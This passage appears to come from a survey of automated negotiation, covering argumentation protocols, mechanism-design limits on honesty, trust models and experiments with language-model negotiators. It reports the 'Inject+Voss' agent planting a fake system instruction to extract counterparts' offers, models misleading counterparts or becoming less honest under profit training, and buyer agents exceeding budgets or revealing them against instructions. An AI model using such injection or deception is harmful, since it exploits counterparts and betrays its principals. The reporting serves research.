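Ramchurn and colleagues summarise this as a 26% improvement in the utility of the deals made, with 21 times fewer messages. The 26% compares 2.02 with 1.60 in the last column, where a failed encounter counts as zero. The deals themselves were worth only about 10% more, and most of the gain came from encounters that would otherwise have ended without a deal.

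Better offers also account for part of the 10%. When Ramchurn and colleagues added rewards to the standard tactics, the value of a deal rose only from 1.84 to 1.90. The new tactic also searches for offers that concede on the issues the other side cares about most. An agent could do this without promising anything, so the 10% overstates the gain from rewards.

Rewards reduce the number of messages because a promise narrows the range of deals left to discuss in the second negotiation. The exact ratio is less certain because Ramchurn and colleagues say that two seconds allow about 300 messages, yet the agents without rewards averaged 547 offers with a one-second deadline.

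When agents with the new tactic met agents that added rewards to standard tactics, both earned about 0.96 on average, so rewards did not simply move value from one side to the other. An agent could still claim a larger share by demanding more. When its opponent's target was fixed at 0.5, an agent that aimed for more than 0.7 over the two negotiations gained steadily while its opponent's utility fell sharply.

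The method stops working when agents discount the future heavily. Once discounting made the whole second negotiation worth less to an agent than its target of 0.5, the agent could no longer ask for rewards, and the number of offers rose. A long delay before the second negotiation had a similar effect. Ramchurn and colleagues also left trust out of the experiment, so the agents always keep their promises. The estate manager's promise to handle a factory's waste for decades would be harder to value than a discount that arrives a second later.

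### Arguing about who owes what

Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, moved from pairs of agents to a society of 30. Each agent has 20 to 30 tasks, worth £1,000 each on average, and needs to buy services from others to complete them. Their roles also bring obligations. An agent in one role might owe a service to anyone in another role, or a penalty of 100 if it refuses.

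The agents do not know everyone's roles, and this leads to disputes. Suppose agent A owes agent B a service but does not know that B has the role that entitles it to the service. A refuses and pays nothing, although B expected 100. They can settle the matter in three steps:

1. B asks A to justify paying nothing.
2. A replies that it knows of no obligation.
3. B names its role and the obligation that follows from it, and A corrects its records.

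In the baseline, agents can claim penalties but cannot argue about them. When agents lacked half the information about roles, those that argued sent 294,322 negotiation messages, while baseline agents sent 335,424, about 14% more. The arguments added only 0.2% to the number of messages, because a corrected record helps in every later negotiation. In one run, arguing agents started with 60% of the information about obligations and ended with about 90%, while agents that could not argue learned nothing. The society of arguing agents also earned more in total.

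Arguing made no difference when agents had perfect information, because they had nothing to correct, or when they knew of no obligations, because they never noticed that anyone had broken one. When agents had many roles, arguing clearly helped only if they lacked 80–90% of the information, because an agent that did not know of one obligation could rely on another.

In other versions, a buyer agent whose proposal is refused can ask why. The other agent may lack the skill for the task or want a higher price, and the buyer can use either answer in later negotiations. Agents that asked after the first refusal earned about as much as those that waited until the last refusal, but sent far fewer messages, which is a reason to design agents to ask early.

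Karunatillake and colleagues also let agents trade obligations. An agent could give up a claim it did not need in exchange for a stronger claim on a service it did need. The share of tasks completed rose from 61.5% to 69.4% when agents traded claims they could not use at the time, and to 71.9% when they traded claims on less valuable future tasks. The number of messages fell by 10.1% and 13.8%, respectively. These trades increased joint value, as the waste-handling clause did in the lease.

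The results depend on the generous assumption that a routine in the program can tell the agents whether a disputed statement is true. When Karunatillake and colleagues made this routine fail to reach a verdict in 60% or 80% of disputes, arguing still did better than not arguing. But the experiment did not test disputes in which one agent convinces the other of a falsehood. That would leave the deceived agent worse informed than before, whereas a dispute without a verdict leaves both agents' beliefs unchanged.

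In another test, the agents withheld any fact about roles if the obligations it created for them would outweigh the rights. The society earned slightly less and sent more messages. Because all the agents did this, the result does not show whether a single agent would profit from withholding facts while the others shared theirs.

### When it is better to ask someone else

An agent that gets a refusal can also look for another partner, an option that comparisons between two agents leave out. Karunatillake and Jennings studied this option with 75 agents in *Is it worth arguing?* Each agent has a task that takes 50 steps and earns it about £10,000. It needs services from other agents to do the task, and it pays a penalty for every delay.

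When a seller refuses an agent's proposal, the agent can argue or evade. If it argues, it learns why the seller refused and makes a new proposal. The seller may be busy, name a minimum price or suggest another time. If the agent evades, it makes a single offer at the highest price it can afford and moves on if the seller refuses. When neither method finds a partner, the agent delays its task by one step.

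When each agent knew only one possible partner for each type of service, the agents that only evaded paid £394,250 in penalties altogether, or more than half of an average reward per agent. The strategies that used arguments averaged £213,487. The advantage of arguing disappeared as the agents came to know more partners, and once they knew about five for each service, always evading led to lower penalties than always arguing. The table shows the results when every agent knew all the others.

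| Strategy | Messages | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Always evade | 33,837 | £21,689 |
| Evade, and argue only with the last partner | 28,500 | £15,801 |
| Argue with the first partner, then evade | 38,608 | £14,874 |
| Always argue | 51,425 | £24,919 |

Always arguing took 52% more messages than always evading and led to slightly higher penalties. Karunatillake and Jennings attribute this to the lower prices that arguing buyers got sellers to accept. Another buyer could then offer more, and the seller would break the first agreement at no charge. A cancellation fee might therefore have made arguing look better.

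The penalties measure the whole society's loss from delay, regardless of who pays whom. An evading buyer avoids delays partly by giving the seller nearly all the gain, so a buyer that cares about its own profit may still prefer to argue. An investor in the computer assembler's position should argue hard if only one site suits it. If twenty estates offer similar plots, it should make a good offer, move on after a refusal, and save its arguments for the last few estates.

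In this market, the agents that always argued sent far fewer messages when refusals came with reasons than when they did not. Even with reasons, though, bargaining took more messages than walking away.

### What the simulations have in common

In each of these experiments, the researchers wrote both the arguing agents and the baseline agents. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how good the baseline, such as Ramchurn and colleagues' standard tactics, is.

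The agents are also honest or at least reliable. Karunatillake and colleagues exclude deception in both of their studies, and Ramchurn and colleagues' agents keep every promise. This favours arguing, because statements are most useful when the listener can believe them.

The domains are also small. The agents negotiate over four issues or three types of service, and the designer knows beforehand which facts could matter. In a real lease, an investor might ask whether the waste plant can treat solvents, and an agent whose designer never thought of solvents could not answer. But the simulations may also understate what arguing could achieve in larger domains, because small ones leave little to discover.

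Evidence of how arguing affects deals has always been scarce. Black (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, found few simulations of arguing agents and named two notable ones on negotiation. One concerns social commitments, and in the other, agents share their underlying goals and alternative ways to reach them. Kok, Meyer and colleagues, in *Testing the Benfits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, observed that researchers often assume arguing has benefits, and that agents in earlier experiments lacked a full logic for building arguments. Hussain and Toni's agents are a partial exception, because they used assumption-based argumentation (ABA) to apply simple policies about when to give reasons.

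### Persuasion between language models

Agents built on language models bargain in ordinary sentences, so they can give reasons without a formal protocol. The largest test so far is a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes its 180,098 negotiations. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote the agents' instructions in plain language. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The sale involved only price, but the contracts had several terms, so the parties could create value by trading one term for another.

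Vaccaro and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding the other side's needs, and dominance meant firmly pressing one's own. They related these scores to the results.

| Result | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | more often | less often |
| Joint value in the contract scenarios, counting failed talks | higher | no significant effect |
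| Joint value when there was a deal | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Own points in the contract scenarios when there was a deal | fewer | more |

Warmth therefore raised joint value because more negotiations ended in a deal, not because the deals were better. Warm agents tended to do slightly worse for themselves in the deals they reached. Most of the gain from Ramchurn and colleagues' rewards also came from avoiding failure. Dominance mainly affected how the value was split. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but lost some of this advantage through failed talks.

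Vaccaro and colleagues also examined the language of the transcripts. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language, and all three behaviors were associated with more deals. Questions matter most for arguing because they let one agent find out what another needs. But people chose their agents' instructions, so warm agents may also have been given other good advice, and the analysis does not separate the effect of good reasons from that of a polite tone. The agents also met as strangers, with no later deals at stake.

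MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the agents in the paper, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for itself and for the other side.

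The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared in writing before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by analysing its role, rating the importance of each issue and setting a walk-away point. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that earned the most points in the contract scenarios used this kind of preparation and hid its reasoning from the other side. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and second for the impression it left on its counterparts. Like the ARGUGRID agents that sent only offers, it used much of its reasoning privately to decide what to propose.

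These results may not hold in every market. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, a co-author of the study, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. Alternatives also mattered in Karunatillake and Jennings's simulations, where what an agent should do after a refusal depended on how many other partners it had.

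### Taking a larger share

Some tactics that work on language models create no value. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, sent its counterparts a fake system instruction that told them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and assured them that the agent would not see the answers. Whenever a counterpart proposed something worse than the best offer it had listed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on counterparts.

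In a simple sale, learning the other side's limit can only shift the price. In the simulations, revealing a constraint helped both sides find a deal, whereas "Inject+Voss" used the information to leave the other side with as little as possible. If an experiment reports only how much one agent earned, readers cannot tell which of these happened.

Differences in ability between agents also affect the share each side gets. According to Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail price negotiations than if the two agents had been equally capable. For a firm that buys in bulk, 2% could be worth far more than a better agent costs, but the advantage disappears if every firm upgrades its agent.

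*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which reason with probabilities, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents captured the most value, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Designed agents against language models

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran a tournament in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargain over the price of a shipment in at most twelve turns. A matching procedure then pairs them, so an agreed deal can still fall through if one side has a better one. Nine designed or trained programs took part, from simple rules to reinforcement learning, along with nine language models.

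The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. The first program predicts the other side's next offer from the trend so far and chooses the price with the highest expected value. The second learned to imitate the first. The language models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. deepseek-r1:70b secured a match in only 2.5% of cases because it often exceeded the 90-second response limit. llama3.3:70b earned the highest average profit of all the agents on the shippers' side, though the difference could be due to chance.

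Among the designed programs, a high rate of agreement also did not guarantee a good price. With equal numbers of shippers and carriers, the simplest carrier program won a match in 93% of cases but charged on average $46 less than the going rate. The program that imitated the price optimiser won a match in 79% of cases and earned $98 above the rate. A program trained by reinforcement learning without rivals earned $90 above the rate, but its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers became scarce, a drop that a test with only two agents would not have revealed.

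No published experiment appears to have compared agents that argue in a formal logic such as ABA with language-model negotiators. The freight market would suit a first test. Its carriers know a route's going rate exactly, while its shippers have only a rough estimate. At present, both can only propose prices, accept or end the talks. In the test, carriers could also support their prices with evidence, and shippers could ask for it. The test would need to measure the joint value and each side's share separately, and to include carriers that misstate the going rate, since they would profit if shippers believed them.

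## Incentives to lie or withhold arguments

The simulated agents in the last section mostly told the truth and kept their promises because their designers made them. An agent built by a rival firm may lie or break its promises, and the minimal concession strategy offers a simple way to profit from lying.

### A false limit

In the rent example, the investor would pay up to $45 per square metre and the manager would accept $42. If the investor opens, they settle on $44. If the investor's agent falsely claims it can pay at most $43, the negotiation set shrinks to $42 and $43. The investor offers $42, the manager asks for $43, the investor has to concede at step 3, and the manager accepts $43. The lie saves the investor $1 per square metre, and nothing in the exchange looks suspicious.

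The theorem that two agents using the strategy are in equilibrium still holds despite this. Dung and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's preferences, so the manager could ignore the claim and bargain over all four rents. The theorem is about different ways of bargaining over a given set of deals, but the lie changes that set before the bargaining starts. A designer can therefore rely on the theorem only where the limits are public or each side can check them.

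The manager can lie too. The table shows the rent in each case.

| | Manager gives its true minimum, 42 | Manager claims 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor gives its true maximum, 45 | 44 | 45 |
| Investor claims 43 | 43 | no lease |

Either side gains a dollar by lying to an honest opponent, so honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium. If both lie, they lose a lease worth a combined $3 per square metre to them.

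A liar usually doesn't know the other side's limit, so it risks losing the deal. Suppose the manager is honest, the investor thinks the manager's minimum is equally likely to be 42, 43, 44 or 45, and the protocol holds the investor to whatever maximum it claims.

| Claimed maximum | Rent if the minimum is 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | Investor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (true) | 44 | 44 | 45 | 45 | $0.50 |
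| 44 | 43 | 44 | 44 | no lease | $1.00 |
| 43 | 43 | 43 | no lease | no lease | $1.00 |
| 42 | 42 | no lease | no lease | no lease | $0.75 |

The investor's average is lowest when it is honest, even though it has to stand by its claim. Claiming 44 causes no combined loss, since the only lease it prevents would have been worth nothing to either side. Claiming 43 also prevents a lease that would have been worth a dollar to the manager.

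### What no bargaining scheme can achieve

Better rules can reduce this problem but often cannot remove it, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved for a simple sale under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single object, and both care only about their average gain in money.
- Each knows what the object is worth to itself. The other side knows only the range of possible values and how likely they are, and neither value gives any information about the other.
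- Every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so the sale may or may not be worthwhile.

No set of rules can then meet all four of these requirements: honesty is an equilibrium, neither side expects to lose by taking part, the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

The proof covers every bargaining game because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a game, a broker could ask each player for its value in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and impose the outcome. If a player could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if its value were different, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider a broker who receives honest reports, and the result still holds when more rounds of offers or messages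 are added.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the loss when each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range. If that range is $40 to $50 in rent, then under the best possible rules the parties sign a lease only if the investor's maximum exceeds the manager's minimum by at least $2.50.

The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the investor's price is at least the manager's, the rent is the average of the two. In equilibrium, a manager with a minimum of $42 asks for $43.83, and an investor with a maximum of $45 offers $44.17, so the rent is $44. With a maximum of $44, the investor would offer only $43.50, and the two would miss a lease worth $2 to them together. Over all possible limits, they miss 7 in 16 of the worthwhile leases. Most of these are worth little, so the loss is about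 16% of the possible gains. A subsidy could prevent this loss, but it would have to average at least $1.67 per negotiation, as much as the leases are worth on average.

Efficient trade can still be possible when the theorem's conditions are not met. If everyone knows that the manager's minimum is below $43 and the investor's maximum is above it, a fixed rent of $43 always works. The theorem's conclusion can also fail when only a few values are possible. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads to a sale exactly when one is worthwhile. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that risk aversion also greatly improves the chances of efficient trade.

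Contracts with several terms are less clear-cut. In *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) note that truthful trade becomes possible if an outsider fixes the price and the parties have to trade only when both gain at that price. They show that it becomes impossible again when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two different assets whose prices are open. Efficient trade can be possible if one party owns both assets and they are substitutes, or if each party owns one and the two are worth more together. It is impossible if one party owns both and they are worth more together, or if each party owns one and they are substitutes. The result for a single owner depends on the owner sometimes being better off after giving up one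 asset, as can happen with patents that carry maintenance fees.

The theorem concerns values that nobody can verify, so each side can report any number in its range. Evidence limits what a side can claim, because an estate manager cannot show a signed funding agreement that does not exist. Arguments backed by evidence can therefore rule out some false claims, which offers and unsupported claims cannot do.

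### Invented facts and empty threats

Protocols for arguing check some statements more than others. *Agent dialogues with conflicting preferences*, by Amgoud and Parsons, describes a system in which an agent may assert a statement only if it has an acceptable argument for it, and the other agents may demand its grounds. An agent needs no grounds to state a preference. The investor's agent would therefore need a reason to say that the estate's waste plant cannot treat solvents, but not to say that it prefers a rent of $43. Each agent also checks for itself whether it has an acceptable argument, so a dishonest designer could leave that check out.

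An agent that hears a threat has to work out whether the speaker would want to carry it out, because a threat is neither true nor false when it is made. Suppose the manager threatens to end the talks unless the investor pays $45, but has no other applicant. The manager would rather lease at $44 than leave the plot empty, so an investor that knows this can ignore the threat. The rule that three standstills end the talks makes a similar threat credible, because the protocol ends them even if the manager no longer wants to.

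A speaker may no longer want to keep a promise after the other side has performed. Handling the factory's waste costs the manager 50 cents per square metre, so once the investor has signed, the manager will be tempted to stop unless the expected penalty is higher than that.

### When revealing every argument is the best strategy

An agent can also mislead by withholding an argument. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, study this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested players to a good result. In their model, each agent has a private set of arguments, and all agents submit at the same time, each handing in as many of its arguments as it likes. A judge combines the arguments and accepts those in the grounded extension, the most cautious of the standards described earlier. Each agent wants as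 many of its own arguments accepted as possible.

An outside verifier removes any agent that makes up an argument, so inventing doesn't pay. Rahwan and Larson consider hiding an argument more insidious because it is "almost impossible to detect". Their example has five abstract arguments and three agents. The lease can supply the content:

| Argument | Held by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: The waste plant's upgrade failed its inspection | estate manager | B |
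| B: The upgrade lets the plant treat solvents | engineering firm | C |
| C: The estate cannot dispose of solvents | rival estate | D and E |
| D: The estate can take all the factory's waste | estate manager | none |
| E: A rent of $44.75 is fair because it covers all waste disposal | estate manager | none |

If everyone reveals everything, nothing attacks A, so the judge accepts it. A defeats B, which leaves C standing, and C defeats D and E. The judge therefore accepts only one of the manager's arguments, A. If the manager hides A, the inspection result, B stands and defeats C, and the judge accepts two of the manager's arguments, D and E. The investor may then sign for a plant that cannot treat its waste.

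The manager gains by hiding A because A undermines the manager's own case through a chain of three attacks. Rahwan and Larson call any chain with an odd number of attacks an indirect defeat. They prove that if no agent has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own arguments, revealing everything is each agent's best strategy, whatever the others do. A newly revealed argument can harm only the arguments it directly or indirectly defeats, so under this condition an agent cannot harm its own case by revealing one.

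They also state that the condition is necessary, but this is too strong. Their proof uses only the example above. Suppose the manager can also show that a contractor collects solvents from the estate every week, which attacks C. The judge will then accept D and E whether or not the manager reveals the failed inspection, so the manager loses nothing by revealing it, although A still indirectly defeats D. This graph comes from a later paper by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, which uses it to make the same point about a different kind of agent.

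In that paper, each agent cares about a single argument and uses the rest to get it accepted. This fits a negotiation better, since the manager mainly wants the investor to accept E. Honesty is the best strategy if none of an agent's own arguments directly or indirectly defeats the one it cares about.

If no verifier stops agents from inventing arguments, the paper's guarantee of honesty needs a second condition, that no argument an agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend the one it cares about. This condition will rarely hold in business. For example, a manager who has no contractor to collect solvents would gain by inventing one.

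The result also depends on the standard of acceptance. Many of the agents described so far use preferred extensions. There may be several of these, so the judge has to choose one. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that in general no rule can choose among them without bias and still make honesty the best strategy.

A negotiation between two firms usually has no neutral judge, and the firms care about the terms as well as the arguments. Suppose the investor has to start production by March. This is a good argument for an early lease, and the manager would accept it. But the manager would also learn that delay is expensive for the investor and could hold out for a higher rent. The investor may therefore withhold the argument, even though it is true and the manager could not rebut it.

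### Evidence, commitments and repeated dealing

Requiring documents works well against invented facts, and it can also help against hidden ones if the listener knows which document to expect. If the investor's agent assumes that the waste plant works unless someone reports a failure, the manager gains by hiding one. The designer could instead have the agent accept the plant only after the manager shows an inspection certificate. A manager with a good certificate would show it, so silence then counts against the plant.

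When no document exists, the listener can consider who made the claim. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2012) describe a formal system that links the grounds of an argument to the agent that supplied them, so the listener can take into account how much it trusts that agent.

With a commitment store, the manager can object if the investor claims a maximum of $43 and later offers $44. But the table of claimed maximums showed that holding an agent to its claimed limit does not make honesty more profitable than lying. Commitments work better for promises, because a contract can set a penalty for breaking them.

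The prospect of further business can replace a penalty for breaking a contract. Suppose a provider earns 1 from a deal if it breaks the contract, 1/2 if it honours it, and nothing if the buyer refuses to deal. The buyer leaves for good after one breach, and each honoured deal leads to another with probability *p*. A provider that always honours its contracts earns an average total of 1/2 ÷ (1 − *p*), whereas one that breaks the first contract earns 1. Honouring contracts therefore earns more if *p* is above 1/2. An industrial estate may lease land to a given investor only once, so it has this incentive only if other investors hear how it treats its tenants.

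### Trust from delivery records and contract clauses

A buyer that has dealt with a supplier before can estimate whether the supplier will keep its promises. Matt, Morge and Toni (2010), in *Combining statistics and arguments to compute trust*, start from an older method by Yu and Singh that uses only past dealings. The buyer sorts these into satisfactory, poor and unclear. Its trust is the share of satisfactory deals, and its distrust is the share of poor ones. The buyer deals with the supplier again if trust exceeds distrust by a chosen margin, which is larger for a more cautious buyer.

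Suppose a supplier has made 100 deliveries, 70 on time and 30 late, so trust exceeds distrust by 0.4. A buyer who requires a margin of 0.3 accepts every contract from this supplier, and a buyer who requires a margin of 0.5 rejects every contract, whatever the contract contains.

Matt, Morge and Toni add arguments about the contract on offer. A clause that guarantees punctual delivery is an argument for trusting the supplier, and the lack of one is an argument against. If the supplier has broken most such clauses in the past, this attacks the argument for trust and cuts its strength from 1 to 0.25. The past deals also determine how much the arguments count:

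weight = (share of good deals overall − share of good deals without a clause) ÷ (share of good deals without a clause)

Suppose 40 of the 100 deliveries had no clause on punctuality and 16 of those were on time, a share of 0.4. The weight is then (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. If the new contract has no clause, trust falls to 0.7 ÷ 1.75 = 0.4, the on-time share for deals without one. With a clause, it rises to (0.7 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 0.83. Both buyers now accept a contract with the clause and reject one without it.

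In their simulation, a buyer makes up to 1,000 decisions about one provider. For each of availability, security, privacy and reliability, a contract has an 80% chance of containing a clause. A deal is satisfactory only if all four turn out well. The table shows the share of correct decisions when the provider never breaks a clause.

| Buyer's margin | Past deals only | Past deals and arguments |
|---|---|---|
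| 0.5 or less | 27.04% | 78.98% |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | 72.86% | 78.98% |
| 0.75 or more | 72.86% | 72.86% |

The large gain in the first row is partly due to a weak baseline. The buyer without arguments accepted every deal, though only about 27% were satisfactory. A buyer that refused every deal would have been right about 73% of the time. The buyer with arguments was right only six percentage points more often than that, although it also made some good deals.

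The older method ignores clauses, and the simulation does not include a buyer that keeps separate records for deals with and without them. In the delivery example, such a buyer would see that 54 of the 60 deliveries with a clause were on time and could use that 90% rate directly.

Matt, Morge and Toni also let the provider choose how often to break its contracts, using the same profits of 1, 1/2 and 0 as above. When the buyer used arguments, the provider's most profitable rate of breach was 20 percentage points lower than without them for margins up to 0.5. The difference disappeared at 0.7. More cautious buyers faced more breaches under both methods, because a provider with fewer chances to deal sought the most profit from each one.

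A buyer can build up a record like this only if it eventually learns what happened. The buyer learns whether a delivery was late, but the manager never learns whether the investor could have paid $45. Trust based on past conduct therefore protects against broken promises much better than against lies about limits.

### Deception between language models

Agents built on language models can mislead each other without being programmed to lie. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each model played both buyer and seller. In some trials, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only the range of its opponent's limit. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered the rice at $1.95 and called this a fair price.

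Another language model rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, and their average scores fell between 1.0 and 1.3 (1 means misleading but technically true). The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, yet they took 58% to 70% of the gains on average, the opposite of what game theory predicts. They often opened with an offer beyond their opponent's true limit, while the informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Dishonesty did the informed agents little good, but newer models may be better at exploiting what they know.

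An agent can bargain hard without lying. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models whose limits were private. The most successful model, which won the largest share of the gains and had the highest rate of deals, opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close. A rule against lying would not stop this tactic, because an opening offer is not a claim about the agent's limit. Even the strongest agents missed some worthwhile deals, which Bergemann and colleagues relate to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

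Training can make dishonesty more effective. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its bargaining profit, it won better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, both bargained aggressively, the results favoured the seller, and their deals produced less total value than before the training.

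## Whether an agent represents its principal

A principal can end up with a bad contract even when the other side is honest, because errors can enter at each step between its wishes and the signed contract. In the lease example, the investor has to turn its wishes into goals and ranks. The agent then combines these with beliefs about the sites, exchanges messages with the estate manager and agrees on terms.

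### What a formal agent guarantees

Matt and colleagues prove that an option is admissible exactly when it is dominant, taking as given the options, the goals, the features of each option, and the beliefs that connect features to goals. Suppose the guest in their lodging example uses a wheelchair and the student hall has no lift. If nobody listed step-free access as a goal, the hall is still dominant and the proof still holds, but the guest cannot reach the room.

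A formal agent's choice therefore always follows from the goals and beliefs it was given, and anyone can trace the choice back to them, but those goals may not be the principal's.

Suppose the investor plans to double the factory in ten years but forgets to tell the agent. The agent may choose site A, which has no room to expand, and correctly explain that it offers port access, skilled labour and flood safety. The investor may notice that the list doesn't include room to expand, but nothing in the explanation points to the omission.

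Two experiments at the AI company Anthropic show how much a short interview can miss. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees traded books through agents that had each chatted with their person for about five minutes. The employees also ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. In *Project Deal* (2026), an agent bought its person a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A firm can write its agent a longer specification, but it can still leave out whatever seems too obvious to state.

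**Misstated ranks.** The investor ranked port access 3 and flood safety 2. As with the house buyer's ranked goals, the agent then accepts any flood risk to guarantee port access, although the investor may only have meant that the port matters somewhat more. The trace is more useful here than for a missing goal, because it shows which comparison decided the choice. Before talks begin, the agent could ask whether the investor would take a site that floods over a dry one whose road is unfinished, since that is easier to answer than a question about numbers.

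Sharing facts can correct false beliefs in a principal's own agent as well as the other side's. If the investor's agent wrongly believes that the government has not funded the road, the investor can add the fact that it has, and the agent will recalculate. But someone has to find the mistake first, which takes effort when the agent has dozens of rules.

A message changes an ABA agent's conclusion only if it bears on one of the agent's assumptions. The manager can remove the doubt about the road by sending the funding agreement. Flattery has no effect, because no rule refers to it, and the manager cannot change the investor's goals unless the designer allows it. This restriction does not protect the investor from a false document, and it makes the agent ignore good reasons that its designer did not anticipate. The record shows which message changed which conclusion.

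A formal agent can accept only deals in its negotiation set. If the investor has authorised leases of up to 20 years at up to $45 per square metre and the manager proposes 50 years at $40, the agent has to refuse, and it cannot tell whether the investor would have welcomed the offer. If the bank cuts the investor's loan during the talks, the agent will keep bargaining up to $45 until someone changes the limit.

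According to Toni's *Argumentative agents for online deal-making*, ARGUGRID's response to such problems was to let people follow the process at any stage and intervene. Such oversight is plausible for a single purchase with four suppliers. But Toni gave no figures on how often users caught a wrong goal or belief, and a firm with thousands of small contracts will not read thousands of disputes. For such a firm, the arguments mainly help explain a bad contract afterwards.

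### Agents that take instructions in plain words

A language model can accept instructions that a formal agent has no rule for. One participant in Project Deal told his agent that he would be trading with coworkers and wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler. But there is no proof that a model will follow such instructions, so researchers have to measure how well it does.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Buyers had instructions to accept only deals within their budget. GPT-4o-mini broke this rule least often, in 0.36% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B most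 often, in 11.76%. Sellers agreed to prices below wholesale in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases, depending on the model.

A line of code that compares the price with the budget could have blocked the purchases that went over budget, but it would not have stopped buyers from paying too much within their budget. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so. Discounts also tended to shrink as budgets grew, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points.

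In the same experiment, sellers with weaker agents lost more than buyers, who lost roughly 2%. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, these sellers received 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 received when it sold to itself. GPT-3.5 received 14% less. These percentages are for the price, and since the goods cost the seller the same, profit fell by a larger percentage.

The nine models date from 2025 or earlier. In the later procurement experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the strongest models signed no loss-making contracts. But an agent can respect a limit and still represent its principal badly, as Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found in 2026. Its buyers ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and its seller always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each buyer knew the highest price its user would pay. A score of 1 meant the user got all the gain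 available between the two sides' limits, and 0 meant the seller did.

Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers' scores clustered near 0. The three newer models usually followed the steps of a competent negotiator but still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and press for the best outcome raised its score by only 0.12.

One possible reason is that the seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so as the seller lowered its price, the first one the buyer could accept was likely to be just below that limit. A buyer that took it would have obeyed its instructions but given away nearly all the gain. The minimal concession strategy avoids this by opening with the agent's best deal and treating the limit as a last resort. A principal who uses a language model could give it a target price and leave the limit to a separate program that checks each deal before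 signing.

### Comparing offers and resisting manipulation

When there are several sellers, an agent also has to compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates markets in which customers' agents order from restaurants or hire contractors. A purchase satisfies a customer only if it includes every requested item and amenity. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they received the three best matches for each request.

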